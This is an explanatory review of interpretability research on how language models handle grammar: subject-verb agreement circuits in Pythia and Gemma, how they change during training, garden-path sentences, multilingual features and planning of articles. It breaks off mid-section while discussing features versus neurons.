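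## How do language models make the verb agree with its subject?

The models that researchers have examined seem to choose the verb in three steps. Units at the subject encode whether it is singular or plural, attention carries this information to the last word before the verb, and units there raise the score of the matching form. Researchers have given versions of this account for models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. These versions differ in how many units are involved and in how much of the model's preference those units explain.

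### The feature circuit in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues annotated the 86 nodes in their circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. One example is "The athlete that the managers like", which should be followed by "does". At "athlete", features in the early layers respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. At "that", other features respond to the start of a clause. At "like", where the model has to predict the verb, attention brings in the subject's number, and features that the researchers call verb form discriminators promote either singular or plural verbs.

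They describe two paths through these nodes. In the first, embedding and MLP features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs in general. The second starts the same way, but features that detect the start of a clause or phrase help carry the number to the end of the clause. The word "that" therefore seems to relay the subject's number.

This account is partial, with a faithfulness of only 0.21. The rest of the model's preference depends on nodes below the threshold. Those nodes might be weaker number detectors and weaker verb promoters, in which case the two paths roughly describe the whole mechanism, or they might do something that the diagram doesn't show.

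Marks and colleagues found evidence against a separate hidden mechanism. When they ablated just a few nodes from their agreement circuits, the model could no longer do the task, even with every error node left in place. An independent mechanism among the weaker nodes would have kept working. The strong nodes are therefore probably indispensable, but we still don't know what the weaker ones add.

The score also says little about the first step, because it covers only layer 2 onwards and the number detectors are mostly in earlier layers. And agreement across a relative clause may be an unusually hard case, because Marks and colleagues report that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance on their agreement tasks overall. (The two node counts may also cover different layers.)

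### One mechanism for several constructions

In Pythia-70M, the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for relative clauses. Many of the shared features respond to both prepositions and words like "that". Linguists consider the two structures quite different, since a relative clause has its own subject and verb, but the model apparently treats both as material that comes between a noun and its verb.

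Marks and colleagues found less overlap with the circuits for simple sentences ("The parents") and for agreement within a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"). These circuits contain many of the same number detectors and verb promoters. But the subject in these sentences is the last word before the verb, so the model does not have to carry the subject's number across other words or detect a boundary between the subject and the verb.

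Part of the difference may come from the method, because the researchers used a node threshold of 0.2 for the two circuits without intervening material and 0.1 for the other two. A feature with an effect of 0.15 in both kinds of circuit would therefore appear only in the diagrams with the lower threshold.

Finlayson and colleagues had earlier seen a similar split in GPT-2 and suggested two distinct mechanisms. The feature circuits fit that explanation, but they fit at least as well with a simpler one, in which a single mechanism skips its middle step when the subject and verb are adjacent.

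### A number-carrying head in English and Spanish

Marks and colleagues trained each attention dictionary on the combined output of all heads in a layer, so their circuit doesn't identify the head that carries the subject's number. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) looked for that head in Gemma 2B, an open model from Google. They applied activation patching to contrastive pairs of English sentences with a relative clause.

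At the last position, head 7 in layer 13 (L13H7) had the largest effect. L17H4 also helped the model produce the correct verb, while L17H7 worked against it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà collected the outputs of L13H7 over the dataset and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction alone clearly separated singular from plural subjects.

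They also found that much of this signal goes through later MLP layers, which produce most of the direct effect on the verb. The MLP in layer 13 contributes the most, and a single neuron in it, number 2069, dominates. A neuron in Gemma multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so its value can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The output of L13H7 pushes neuron 2069 up when the subject is plural, which promotes "are" and "were", and down when the subject is singular, which promotes "is", "has" and "was".

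L13H7 attends broadly over the sentence, which is surprising for a head with this role, while L17H4 concentrates on the subject noun. Patching showed that "that" and the verb after it already contain information about the subject in the middle layers. L13H7 may collect the subject's number from these words, much as the second path in Pythia-70M runs through the clause boundary.

For Spanish, the researchers built sentences of the same form from nouns and verbs that GPT-4 supplied. The same three heads mattered in the same directions. (The MLP in layer 17 contributed more than in English, partly through neurons specific to other languages.) They then took the number direction from the *English* sentences and added it to the output of L13H7 on Spanish ones:

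output of L13H7 ± α · (English number direction)

Adding the direction made the model prefer plural Spanish verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. The other words near the top of the model's predictions hardly changed. The researchers found the direction without using any Spanish sentences, so this is strong evidence that the two languages share a representation of number. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the researchers chose the strength α to make the intervention work.

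They found heads with a similar role in Gemma 7B (L22H6) and Gemma 2 2B (L19H3). Steering Gemma 2 2B with the English direction greatly weakened its preference for the correct Spanish verb form but reversed that preference only for plural subjects.

The earlier evidence came from only two related European languages in one model family. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) tested 29 languages and five model families. Their prompts follow the pattern "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", translated into each language. For each model and language, they patched every attention head in turn and measured how far this restored the correct verb ending. They then correlated the resulting maps of important heads across languages within each model.

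The 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject had clearly similar maps, even when the languages were not closely related. The maps for four languages whose verbs don't change in the tested forms, including Chinese, were less similar. English fell in between, and was closer to the first group when the subject was third-person singular, which is when English verbs take an ending. Attention heads that ranked in the top 20 for both languages in a pair also tended to attend to the same parts of the prompt.

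These prompts state the infinitive and put the pronoun directly before the verb, with no attractor in between, so a model could solve them by completing a conjugation table. Gidi and colleagues also compared the absolute sizes of the effects, so a head that helps in one language and hurts in another could still count as shared. Their study supports shared machinery for choosing the verb ending, but it doesn't test whether the step that carries number across a phrase is also shared.

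### How the circuit changes during training

The Pythia models come with checkpoints saved throughout training, so Yao and colleagues could follow the agreement circuit as it formed. They studied pythia-1b and ten training runs of pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed. In their main test sentences, a phrase comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". A pair of sentences counts as correct only if the model chooses the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject.

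At steps 256 and 512, all the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and each got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9%, but it fell to 91.7% by the end of training. Over the same period, pythia-1b's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, although its average margin in favour of the right verb grew from 3.21 to 3.48. The errors that remain in the final pythia-1b involve nouns whose number differs from the subject's. Yao and colleagues find the decline in accuracy "somewhat mysterious".

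While behaviour stayed fairly stable, the circuit did not. The researchers ranked the MLP neurons at the subject with the attribution method RelP and looked for the smallest top-ranked group that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for agreement. They also scored each attention head at the last position by the smaller of its own necessity and sufficiency. In pythia-1b the results were:

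| Training step | Subject neurons needed for 50% | Head L15H7 | Head L15H2 | Head L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The neuron counts are estimates, because the researchers tested only group sizes that are powers of two and interpolated between them, but a fall from 555 to a few dozen is far too large to be an artefact of interpolation. Most of the fall happened after the model had learned the task. The smaller groups consist largely of neurons from the larger ones. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final group.

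The ten smaller models mostly followed the same course. They needed between 345 and 766 subject neurons at step 2,000. Eight of them needed between 6 and 58 at the end, though in two of these the number rose again late in training. The other two had sudden spikes in training loss, and their neuron counts jumped at the same moments. One of these two kept its ability to make verbs agree throughout, but its final group of 30 neurons included none of the 12 from step 50,000. The other lost some of the ability, relearned it, and finished with a group of 255.

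The leading attention head also changed in pythia-1b and in six of the ten smaller models, and none of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. Yao and colleagues checked whether the neurons in pythia-1b changed along with the heads. They intervened on a neuron at the subject, repeated the intervention while blocking its route through one head, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Early in training most of the important neurons worked through L15H7, and by the end most worked through L13H7.

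*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) had already reported something similar for larger units: attention heads and whole MLP layers. The study traced circuits for four tasks, including agreement, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each circuit was the smallest the researchers could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Models of different sizes learned agreement after about the same amount of text. For comparison, Yao and colleagues' 2,000 steps correspond to about 4 billion tokens. Circuits tended to stabilize once a model had learned a task, especially in the bigger models, but components could still change late in training.

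Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size sometimes held steady and sometimes fluctuated, with no clear pattern, whereas Yao and colleagues found a steep decline. The choice of unit probably explains much of this difference. Tigges and colleagues count an MLP layer as one node whether 500 of its neurons matter or 5, so they would not detect sparsification inside the layer. They also found that bigger models have bigger agreement circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the average number of nodes, but this correlation is based on only a handful of models.

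Tigges and colleagues are often cited for the claim that the algorithm stays the same while the parts change, but they tested this only on indirect object identification. For agreement, measurements from pythia-1b suggest that the algorithm does change a little. At step 2,000, L15H7 took the number almost entirely from the subject. The final L13H7 also takes it from the preposition, which acts as a relay. The connection from the preposition has about half the effect of the one from the subject (0.184 against 0.380).

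Tigges and colleagues also observed that Pythia-70M, the weakest model they tested, got worse at agreement towards the end of training. No other model showed such a marked decline on any of the four tasks. Marks and colleagues found their 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M, so that circuit may describe a degraded mechanism.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues next tried to reduce the final circuit in pythia-1b to its essentials. They gathered 21 promising neurons, some by RelP score and some by hand, and removed the three whose loss mattered least. The remaining circuit has three parts:

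- ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12;
- head L13H7, which moves information to the last position (the match with the name of the head in Gemma 2B is a coincidence);
- eight neurons at the last position, in layers 14 and 15.

The ten subject neurons detect plurals. The researchers tested them on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words. One neuron in layer 5 activates at 3.3 on average for plural nouns and at about −0.1 for both singular nouns and words that aren't nouns. The other nine behave similarly, so in this part of the circuit the model represents "singular" mainly as the absence of "plural".

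At the other end of the circuit, one neuron in layer 14 is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have". Two more are active after singular subjects and promote "is", "was" and "has". The other five reduce the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating all five raised that preference by about 25%. The researchers kept these five in the circuit because they wanted to describe the model's own mechanism rather than the best possible one.

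The whole circuit, which includes L13H7 and 18 MLP neurons, is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. When Yao and colleagues intervened on L13H7 and all of the more than 100,000 MLP neurons in the same layers and positions, the scores were only slightly higher, at 83% and 88%.

The neurons contribute less to this result than it suggests. L13H7 alone scores 67% on necessity and 68% on sufficiency, and adding the 18 neurons raises these scores by 11 and 15 percentage points. Moreover, once an experimenter overwrites the head's output, the ten subject neurons can affect the verb only by other routes, so the combined score is a poor test of whether they supply the signal that the head carries. The training results are more informative. On their own, the top-ranked subject neurons reach 50% only when about 31 of them are included, so ten would probably fall short.

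Some of the missing signal may come from even earlier in the model. Yao and colleagues left the MLP in layer 0 out of the circuit because ablating it at the subject did general damage, raising the loss on the correct verb by 0.82, while ablating the MLP in layer 5 hardly changed the loss. They suggest that layer 0 constructs the number information and that the ten neurons only strengthen it and pass it on, which would mean that the circuit begins after the model has detected the number.

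In another test, they left the circuit alone and replaced the values of all the other neurons in the same layers and positions with their values from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number. The average preference for the right verb was 3.54, compared with 3.48 normally. Evidently the other neurons can't override the circuit while layer 0 still supplies the right number. But the circuit isn't the whole mechanism, as the researchers acknowledge, because attention head L15H2 and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal.

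The output of L13H7 has 256 dimensions before the head writes it to the residual stream. To find out how many of them matter, Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping only the component along it between two sentences changes the model's output as much as possible in the intended way. A single direction was 71% necessary and 71% sufficient, slightly more than the whole head. Ablating the other 255 dimensions slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct verb. This second result is more convincing evidence than the first, because a trained search tends to find a direction with a large effect.

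### Does the small circuit work on other sentences?

The researchers found the circuit on sentences with a prepositional phrase and then tested it on other kinds.

| Sentences | Example | Pairs | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 192 | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 192 | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 192 | 76% | 80% |
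| Simple | The guard | 32 | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 80 | 73% | 82% |

The circuit works about as well across relative clauses as across prepositional phrases, which is consistent with the overlap that Marks and colleagues found in a much smaller model. It does somewhat worse on simple sentences, which is also consistent with the feature circuits. New subjects and verbs made almost no difference. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new nouns and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms.

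WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles, so these 80 sentences show that the circuit isn't limited to artificial templates. They are still rather uniform, since nearly all begin with "The", followed by a noun and a phrase such as "of the sculpture". Yao and colleagues also wrote the second sentence of each pair by hand, which sometimes produced odd English ("The affair of the CWGC is").

The circuit's activations can also be moved between constructions. When the researchers took activations from a sentence with a subject relative clause and put them into a sentence with a prepositional phrase and a subject of the opposite number, sufficiency was 97%. Activations from simple sentences worked less well in the other constructions, with sufficiency of 53% to 59%, although activations from those constructions had a strong effect on simple sentences.

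Most small changes to the template did no harm. Sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88% with an extra adjective, an opening phrase like "At the office", or a longer distractor. But with an adverb right before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%, and swapping the whole circuit no longer reversed the model's choice.

Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons at the end work only directly after a noun phrase, but this can't be the full explanation. In the original sentences, swapping L13H7 without any of the neurons had a sufficiency of 68%. If the head carried the same share of the signal after an adverb, whichever neurons receive its output there should still produce a large effect. It seems more likely that other heads take over part of the signal when the last word is an adverb. Sentences with a frequency adverb are common, so the circuit covers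 less ordinary English than the table suggests.

### Comparing the accounts

The three detailed accounts line up as follows.

| | Pythia-70M (Marks and colleagues) | Gemma 2B (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) | Pythia-1b (Yao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the number | Embedding and MLP features at the subject | Patching the subject noun in early layers changes the verb; no individual units identified | Probably layer 0, then ten plural-detecting neurons |
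| Carry it | Attention, partly with the help of boundary features | Mainly one head, in one direction | Mainly one head, in one direction, partly by way of the preposition |
| Choose the form | Features that promote singular or plural verbs | A few neurons, led by one that serves both numbers | Three neurons for the right verb and five against |
| Method | Estimated effects of SAE features and errors | Patching of heads and layers, then analysis of neurons | RelP and hand selection, then ablation and swaps |
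| Overall score | Faithfulness 0.21 | None | Necessity 78%, sufficiency 83% |

The scores in the last row are not comparable because faithfulness is a stricter test than sufficiency, and the 18-neuron circuit might do quite badly on faithfulness.

Although their methods have little in common, all three accounts agree that words between the subject and the verb hold a copy of the subject's number. Attention therefore carries some of this information to the verb in two stages, through the words in between, rather than directly from the subject.

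In both Gemma 2B and pythia-1b, one attention head also carries most of the information about the subject's number, and it uses a single direction to do so. The search in pythia-1b was trained, whereas the principal component analysis in Gemma was unsupervised, so the two results support each other. Results from Yao and colleagues' smaller models suggest that it is common, but not universal, for one head to dominate. By the end of training, the leading head scored above 50% in seven of the ten runs, but only 32% in the weakest.

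Some of the difference between the models in the last step comes from their architecture. Neuron activations in the Pythia models can hardly go below zero, so pythia-1b needs different neurons to promote singular and plural verbs. In Gemma 2B, neuron 2069 promotes either form, depending on the sign of its activation.

The reason the circuit in Pythia-70M looks so much more diffuse is less clear. The model is much smaller and weaker, and the circuit's 86 nodes still leave most of the preference unexplained. But the units are also different, and one head's output could easily be spread over several SAE features. Gemma 2 2B would be a good model for telling these explanations apart, because Marks and colleagues have published a 223-node feature circuit for it and Ferrando and Costa-jussà have identified its main number-carrying head, L19H3. If most of the circuit's attention features at the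 last position came from that head, the two descriptions would be of the same mechanism at different levels of detail.

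## What have feature circuits shown about other grammatical tasks?

In English, subject-verb agreement depends on whether one noun is singular or plural. Researchers have also used sparse features to study tasks that depend on more of the sentence, or on words the model has not yet produced. Some of these studies build full circuits, while others only test sets of features from a single layer.

### Garden-path sentences

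A garden-path sentence seems at first to have one structure but turns out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill seems to be what the politician signed. But if the next word is "was", "the bill" must be the subject of a new clause, and the sentence doesn't say what the politician signed. People read more slowly at that word, so psycholinguists often use these sentences to test theories of how readers build a sentence's structure.

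In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) built feature circuits for two kinds of garden-path sentence, with 24 examples of each. In both kinds, the last noun can be an object or a subject, and the model's next-token prediction shows which reading it favours.

| Kind | Example | Next token if the noun is an object | Next token if it is a subject |
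|---|---|---|---|
| "Politician" sentences (NP/Z) | After the politician signed the bill | , | was |
| "Guitarist" sentences (NP/S) | The guitarist knew the song | . | was |

In both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, "rejected", which needs an object, made the comma more likely, while "arrived", which can't take one, made "was" more likely. On the ambiguous versions, both models favoured the object reading for politician sentences and the subject reading for guitarist sentences. People also find "was" easier to read after guitarist sentences.

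The researchers found the circuits using Marks and colleagues' method for single inputs, which estimates the effect of switching off each feature. They then labelled the features by hand.

| Model | Sentences | Features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Politician | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70M | Guitarist | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Politician | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Guitarist | 179 | 0.07 |

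These scores are poor, even though the researchers left the earliest layers intact when they calculated them. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than a thousand in Gemma-2-2B, too many to label by hand. Hanna and Mueller think the score of 3.48 is so high because the circuit lacks many features that favour the object reading. Their formula also averages the ratio over sentences, so a few sentences on which the full model barely differs from the empty circuit could inflate the result. The circuits are therefore stronger evidence that certain features matter than that those features make up the whole mechanism.

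In Pythia-70M, most features in the early layers detect single words, while some in the later layers respond to sentence structure. One is active where a subordinate clause could end, another on subjects of embedded clauses, and a third mainly on objects and on nouns in prepositional phrases. As expected, the subject features favour "was" and the object features favour the comma or full stop.

Hanna and Mueller also conclude that the models partly rely on irrelevant cues, because features such as a detector for "the" affect which reading is more probable. This is weak evidence, because switching off any word detector removes information about the text, which can shift next-token probabilities for many reasons. A contrastive pair such as "signed" and "arrived" would have excluded the detector for "the".

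The steering experiment is more convincing. For politician sentences, the researchers set the subject features in Pythia-70M to 2.0 at "bill" and the object features to 0. They also set the end-of-clause features to 2.0 at "signed" and 0 at "bill", to make the clause end at "signed". The model then preferred "was". The opposite changes to the subject and object features made it prefer the object reading for guitarist sentences, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The same interventions worked on nearly 16,000 sentences, although the researchers had found the features using a few dozen.

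Steering reversed Gemma-2-2B's preference on the politician sentences. It technically did so on the guitarist sentences too, but the probability of a full stop rose to only 0.4% while that of "was" collapsed. The intervention evidently suppressed the subject reading, but most of the probability went to other words, so it is unclear whether the model adopted the object reading.

### Are both readings active at once?

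Hanna and Mueller tested whether a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous sentence or keeps both available by recording the activations of the readable features in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia-70M. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active. If each sentence activated the features for only one reading, the two averages could not both exceed 50%, so at least some sentences must activate features for both.

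The circuit includes structural features for both readings, which is more informative than the fact that these features were active somewhere in the data. With this version of the method, any feature in the circuit must be active on at least one sentence, because a feature that is inactive on every sentence has an effect of zero and is left out.

The researchers also trained a structural probe, a classifier that predicts the grammatical relation between two words from their activations. For ambiguous sentences, it gave moderate probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where it worked badly. But it also gave some probability to the impossible reading of unambiguous sentences, so this is weak evidence that the model represents both readings.

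These results don't show that the model treats the readings as mutually exclusive. Both continuations are possible after "After the politician signed the bill", so a good next-word predictor needs to give some probability to each. Hanna and Mueller leave open whether the model has any mechanism that recognises the ambiguity.

### Answering questions about the sentence

A complete garden-path sentence has only one reading. "The boy fed the chicken smiled" means that someone fed chicken to the boy, yet people often answer yes when asked whether the boy fed the chicken. Hanna and Mueller wrote two questions for each of their sentences, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. Pythia-70M scored 50%, which is chance. Gemma-2-2B answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for guitarist sentences and 70.9% for politician sentences, so Hanna and Mueller could test whether it reused the earlier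 features.

They found a second set of circuits for the answers, using the probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" as the metric. These circuits shared almost no features with the first set. Shared features made up 0% of all features in either circuit for guitarist sentences and 0.2% for politician sentences. The strongest features in the new circuits were unrelated to sentence structure. Many promoted "Yes" or "No", including some that are active on phrases like "Of course".

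The choice of metric may explain part of this. A feature that supports the correct reading should push towards "Yes" on one question and towards "No" on the other. If the researchers averaged each feature's effects over both questions, these opposite effects would largely cancel, while a feature that always promotes "Yes" would keep its full score.

The interventions don't have this problem because the researchers measured their effect on accuracy. Steering the subject and object features hardly changed accuracy. Removing the ten strongest features for either reading from the circuit for the same kind of sentence changed the number of correct answers by at most one out of 48. So Gemma-2-2B probably answers these questions mostly without the features it used to predict the next word. The researchers found no new structural features in the answer circuits either, so we don't know what the model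 uses instead.

### One predicted word, two mechanisms

Hanna and Mueller chose their sentences by hand, but Marks and colleagues also used an algorithm to find behaviours to study. They represented each piece of text from The Pile by Pythia-70M's activations, its gradients or both, grouped similar pieces into clusters, and computed a feature circuit for every cluster.

In one cluster, the model predicts the word "to". The circuit for this seemingly single behaviour contains two features that promote "to" for different reasons. One promotes it after words that can take an infinitive, as in "want to leave". The other promotes it after objects of verbs or prepositions, as in "asked the committee to leave". (The example phrases are mine.) The second case requires the model to represent the noun's role in the sentence, not just the word itself.

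In another cluster, the model predicts the next number in a sequence. The circuit for this cluster combines general features for counting upwards with several narrow ones that detect patterns such as "A3" followed later by another "A", where the next token should be "4".

Predicting one word can therefore involve more than one mechanism, and averaging a circuit over many sentences can obscure this. Suppose the infinitive feature has an effect of 0.4 on half of the sentences and none on the others, and the object feature has the reverse pattern. Both have an average effect of 0.2, so both pass a threshold of 0.1. The diagram would look the same if both features had an effect of 0.2 on every sentence. Comparing each feature's effects sentence by sentence would distinguish the two cases, but measuring faithfulness wouldn't, because a circuit that contains both features can score well in either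 case.

The evidence for the two "to" mechanisms is qualitative, based on when two features are active and what they promote. Marks and colleagues say that evaluating such clusters and circuits is still an open problem. The algorithm may also have merged two behaviours that a better one would have separated, though a person writing a dataset for "predicting 'to'" could easily make the same mistake.

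Linguistic categories also do not reliably predict how many mechanisms a model uses. The agreement circuits in Pythia-70M handle prepositional phrases and relative clauses in largely the same way. But a single construction may engage a mechanism only some of the time. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) studies questions in which a word like "what" belongs to a gap later in the sentence. Some constructions, called islands, normally block this link, but whether a conjoined verb phrase blocks it depends on what the phrase contains.

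### Grammatical features shared across languages

The studies of agreement across languages found shared attention heads and a shared direction for number. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared SAE features and also covered gender, tense and other properties. It compared Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, with Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages.

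The researchers trained a probe on middle-layer activations for each combination of language and grammatical property, such as gender in French. They then used attribution patching to find the 32 SAE features with the largest effect on each probe, and compared these sets across languages. The overlap, again as a share of all features in either set, reached 50% for some properties, which means two sets of 32 had about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The two models gave similar results, so this kind of sharing does not seem to require a balanced mix of training languages.

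Next, Brinkmann and colleagues ablated features and measured how well the probes still worked. When they removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the probes for Llama-3-8B fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The probes therefore depend mostly on a fairly small group of very general features.

But a probe may rely on information that the language model doesn't use. Brinkmann and colleagues saw signs of this themselves, because some features with a strong effect on a probe had no comparable effect on the text that the model wrote. The training of the SAEs may also have favoured sharing. Their training text was mostly English, which gave them little reason to devote features to details that only occur in, say, Turkish. (The researchers did check that the SAEs reconstruct activations on other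 languages well.)

The researchers tested the features on the model's own output by intervening while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They set one shared feature to a chosen value, for instance to turn a singular into a plural, then used the probes to check the finished translations. One feature was often enough to change the intended property, though not for every property. Other properties rarely changed with it, perhaps because properties shared only 13.9% of their features on average, although singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%.

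This is decent evidence that single features can control grammar in several languages. As in other steering experiments, though, the steering often required activations beyond the normal range, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. The study also covers only one layer and includes no edges between features, so it identifies possible parts of a multilingual circuit without showing how they connect.

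### Is there a general detector for ungrammatical sentences?

Features for number and gender represent properties of correct sentences. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that respond to grammatical mistakes. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs covering 13 areas of grammar, including agreement. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other breaks a rule. The six models they tested, from GPT-2 small to a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 74% to 80% of pairs.

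For each area and layer, the researchers picked the SAE features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences and switched them off. A set of real error detectors should pass three tests:

1. Removing it makes ungrammatical sentences more probable.
2. Removing it leaves grammatical sentences almost unchanged.
3. The effect on ungrammatical sentences is larger than the effect on grammatical ones.

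Many sets passed the first test, but few passed the other two. Only one area of grammar in one model, GPT-2, passed all three in the same layer with the required statistical significance. Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 shows the typical problem. Removing 15 features from layer 10 raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 on average, but it also raised that of grammatical ones by 0.229. Removing random features lowered both by about 0.02. The chosen features clearly affect how probable a sentence is, but the effect depends little on whether the sentence is grammatical.

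Hardy and Padó suggest that their selection score may have missed the right features, that the SAEs may not have learned them, or that the information may be spread over several layers. A simpler reason to expect few error detectors is that a language model computes the probability of each word before it receives that word. In "The keys to the cabinet is", the model has already given "is" a low probability at "cabinet", so a detector that responds to "is" could only affect later words. The agreement circuits promote the matching verb form in advance, without any feature for errors.

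The result also shows that a feature can be more active on one kind of sentence without doing anything specific to that kind. Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found something similar in models trained on artificial languages, including a simplified English grammar. Their SAEs often learned interpretable features, but features that tracked a property of the input did not always affect the model's computation.

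### Attribution graphs and grammar

Published attribution graphs for grammatical prompts seem rare. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues include one agreement graph as an illustration, but most uses of the method concern analogies, acronyms, rhymes, computer code and facts that take several steps to recall. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) applies the method to multilingual models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to models that also process images.

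One possible reason is that grammatical features are harder to label. A person can easily recognise a "Texas" feature from the texts on which it is active, but has to read carefully to recognise one for "end of a subordinate clause". Hanna and Mueller found that automatic labelling was poor at this because it tended to describe the words themselves and miss their grammatical role.

The most detailed grammatical case comes from Hanna and Ameisen, who studied words whose form depends on a word that the model hasn't written yet. They used Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks:

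| Choice | What the example prompt describes | Later word that determines the form | Correct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | The job of a person who looks after financial records | accountant | an |
| "is" or "are" | Five dogs, four of which leave; the prompt stops after "Now there" | 1 | is |
| "el" or "la" | In Spanish, a sea animal with eight tentacles | pulpo (octopus) | el |

The "is" and "are" task is a kind of agreement in reverse, because the model has to choose the verb before its noun appears. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to retrieve whether an earlier noun was singular or plural, whereas after "Now there" it has to work out how many dogs are left.

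All the models usually wrote "a" where "a" was right. The two smallest never wrote "an", the mid-sized ones wrote it more often the larger they were, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The smaller models failed even though they could find the later word. On the "is" and "are" task, models below 14 billion parameters could calculate the right answer and still write "there are 1 dog".

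In the graphs for the largest model, features for "accountant" are active at the last word of the prompt, before the model has written the article. They feed into features that promote "a" or "an", which raise the logit of "an". Hanna and Ameisen call this planning, meaning that a representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

They tested the account on the models themselves. On prompts that a model got right, they set the features for the later word to zero. On prompts that it got wrong, they multiplied these features by five. Where "an" was correct, removing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely, while boosting random features didn't help. Where "a" was correct, neither removing nor boosting the features for the later word had much effect. Apparently "a" is the default, and the model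 needs information about the coming noun mainly to choose "an".

The "accountant" features might instead raise the logit of "an" directly, without any features for choosing an article. To check this, the researchers boosted the same features but froze all the others at their normal values. The effect became much weaker, and the boost now did harm about as often as it helped. This supports the intermediate step in the graph. An attribution graph makes this kind of test possible because it predicts which route the effect should take.

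The mechanism was less reliable in the middle-sized models, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. When they failed to write "an", far fewer features for the coming noun were active than when they succeeded. Boosting the features that were active still helped, so these models seem to have the later steps of the mechanism but often lack a strong enough signal to start them.

Hanna and Ameisen also report success on the "is" and "are" task, where features for the upcoming number were more common when the answer was between 1 and 3. The Spanish task worked less well. The features for the upcoming noun responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender, so they could not by themselves determine whether the model should write "el" or "la".

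## Are learned features needed, or are neurons enough?

Researchers have explained subject-verb agreement with learned features in Pythia-70M and mostly with ordinary neurons in Pythia-1B, and the neuron account is at least as easy to follow. The dictionaries that supply learned features take a lot of computation to train and leave an error that nobody can interpret, so they are worth training only if features do something that neurons can't. The evidence clearly favoured features in 2024, but much of it has since turned out to depend on what counts as a neuron.

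### The case for features

Marks and colleagues searched for agreement circuits in Pythia-70M twice, once among features and once among neurons. Fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Destroying the model's performance took hundreds of neurons, compared with only a few features. (The counts favour features somewhat, because an error node counts as one node but contains all 512 dimensions of the error.)

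Crowdworkers also rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features from the circuits as more interpretable than features picked at random.

But this comparison uses "neuron" in an unusual sense, to mean any single coordinate of the vectors that the dictionaries decompose (the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers). The comparison did not include the neurons inside the MLP layers, which apply the nonlinear function.

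### Editing a classifier by hand

If people can interpret features, they should be able to use them to repair a model. Marks and colleagues tested this with SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects a circuit and removes the features that shouldn't matter to the task.

In "Sparse Feature Circuits", the researchers trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers then computed the classifier's feature circuit, which contained 67 features. For each feature, they read the texts on which it was most active and looked at which words it promoted. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, including a group that promoted words associated with women, and set them to zero.

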